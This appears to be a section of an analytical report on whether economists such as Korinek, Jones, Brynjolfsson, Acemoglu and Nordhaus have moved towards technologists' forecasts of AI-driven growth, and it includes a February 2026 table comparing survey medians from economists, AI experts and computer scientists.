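Korinek's published work moved furthest towards the technologists' scenarios. In May 2023 he and two co-authors estimated how much generative AI would raise cognitive workers' productivity. Ten months later, in a paper with Suh, he explored what would happen if AI could do every task. By September 2026 he was working at Anthropic and had co-written the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. But he has presented the fast outcomes as scenarios without saying how likely they are, so this change of emphasis does not prove that he now expects explosive growth.

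Charles Jones has kept the theory of his 2019 chapter with Aghion but considered much faster versions of it. In his early 2026 work with Tonetti, weak links slow growth so much that an explosion might not be detectable until some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. By that summer he expected something between business as usual and a great acceleration, and in September he co-authored the Anthropic scenarios. The blog Future Economist describes him trying to bridge the gap between economists and technologists at a Berkeley lecture, part of a series on AI risk, where hardly anyone in the audience had a doctorate in economics.

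Jones's figures range from almost no acceleration by 2040 to 15.4% growth in 2029 because they rest on different assumptions about how fast automation spreads. He has not said that the faster assumptions are right, so the difference is not evidence that he rapidly changed his mind.

Brynjolfsson was optimistic throughout, but he changed his view of when the gains would arrive. In the 2023 paper with Baily and Korinek, he placed them in the future. By early 2026 he was arguing that they had begun to appear in American productivity data, though the growth he pointed to in the 2025 data was under 3% a year. In October 2025 he joined Tamay Besiroglu, who expects far larger gains, for a Stanford seminar on why economists and AI researchers disagree about growth, as reported in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

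Acemoglu moved away from the technologists. He gave the Clark Center an uncertain answer in 2023 and a sceptical one in late 2025. In between, he published his estimate of less than 0.1 points a year, which gave him a definite reason to expect little within ten years.

Nordhaus shows no such change. He reached the same conclusion in 2021 as in his drafts from 2015 on, and in 2023 he cast the American panel's only vote against a substantial rise in growth. The Clark Center's summary of the later poll doesn't give his vote, so his latest view is unknown.

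### Whether economists now expect capable AI sooner

Much of this evidence would fit the hypothesis that economists have moved towards technologists on how soon very capable AI will arrive, but have hardly changed their view of how much growth would follow. The part about growth has good support. The OECD economists made the largest upward revision in the table, and their new maximum of 0.9 points of TFP growth corresponds to about 1.4 points of GDP growth once investment has caught up. Even the lower end of Amodei's prediction would require about eight extra points.

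The expert panel provides the best evidence on whether the two groups agree about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the first surveys showed no systematic differences between the beliefs of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. In February 2026 the panel answered a short version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, who published separate results for economists. The table gives the medians. Its "AI experts" column combines people who work in the AI industry with those who work on AI policy.

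| February 2026 | Economists | AI experts | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 54 | 126 | 51 |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| American growth per year, 2045–49, unconditional | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Middle half of forecasts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.1% to 5.6% | 3.7% to 11.1% | 3.8% to 10.0% |

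The economists were about as likely as the AI experts to expect rapid progress, and more likely than the computer scientists. All three groups gave similar growth forecasts for a world with slow progress. They disagreed about the effect of rapid progress, which added 1.5 percentage points to the economists' median growth forecast and 3.5 to the AI experts'. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for 2026.

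This does not show that economists changed their views, because no survey in 2020 asked the same or similar economists about the arrival of capable AI. They may have come to share technologists' views since then, or they may have held similar views all along. The panel's economists also specialise in AI, whereas the main survey by Karger and colleagues included many who do not. In that survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, compared with 15% for AI experts. The institute's published summary of the panel's spring 2026 survey doesn't separate economists from other experts, so the small rise in AI's expected importance cannot be attributed to economists.

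There are signs of movement outside the surveys. McKinsey's 2023 report moved its midpoint for automating half of today's work about a decade earlier. Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI's capabilities had already begun, but they still treated growth of 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. The same month, NBER published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the book from the conference whose organisers required participants to assume that such AI exists. The book shows that the subject has become respectable among economists, but because of that requirement it is weak evidence of when its contributors expect transformative AI.

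Evidence about technologists' growth forecasts is just as thin. The company leaders' predictions are single statements, and the tournament had too few AI experts to show a trend. On the panel, the median AI expert forecast 6.0% growth under rapid progress, which is closer to the economists' 4.0% than to Amodei's 10–15%. At least a quarter of the AI experts expected 11.1% or more in that scenario, so Amodei's view is not unusual among them, but it is far from typical. Much of the apparent gap between economists and technologists comes from comparing typical economists with the most prominent technologists.
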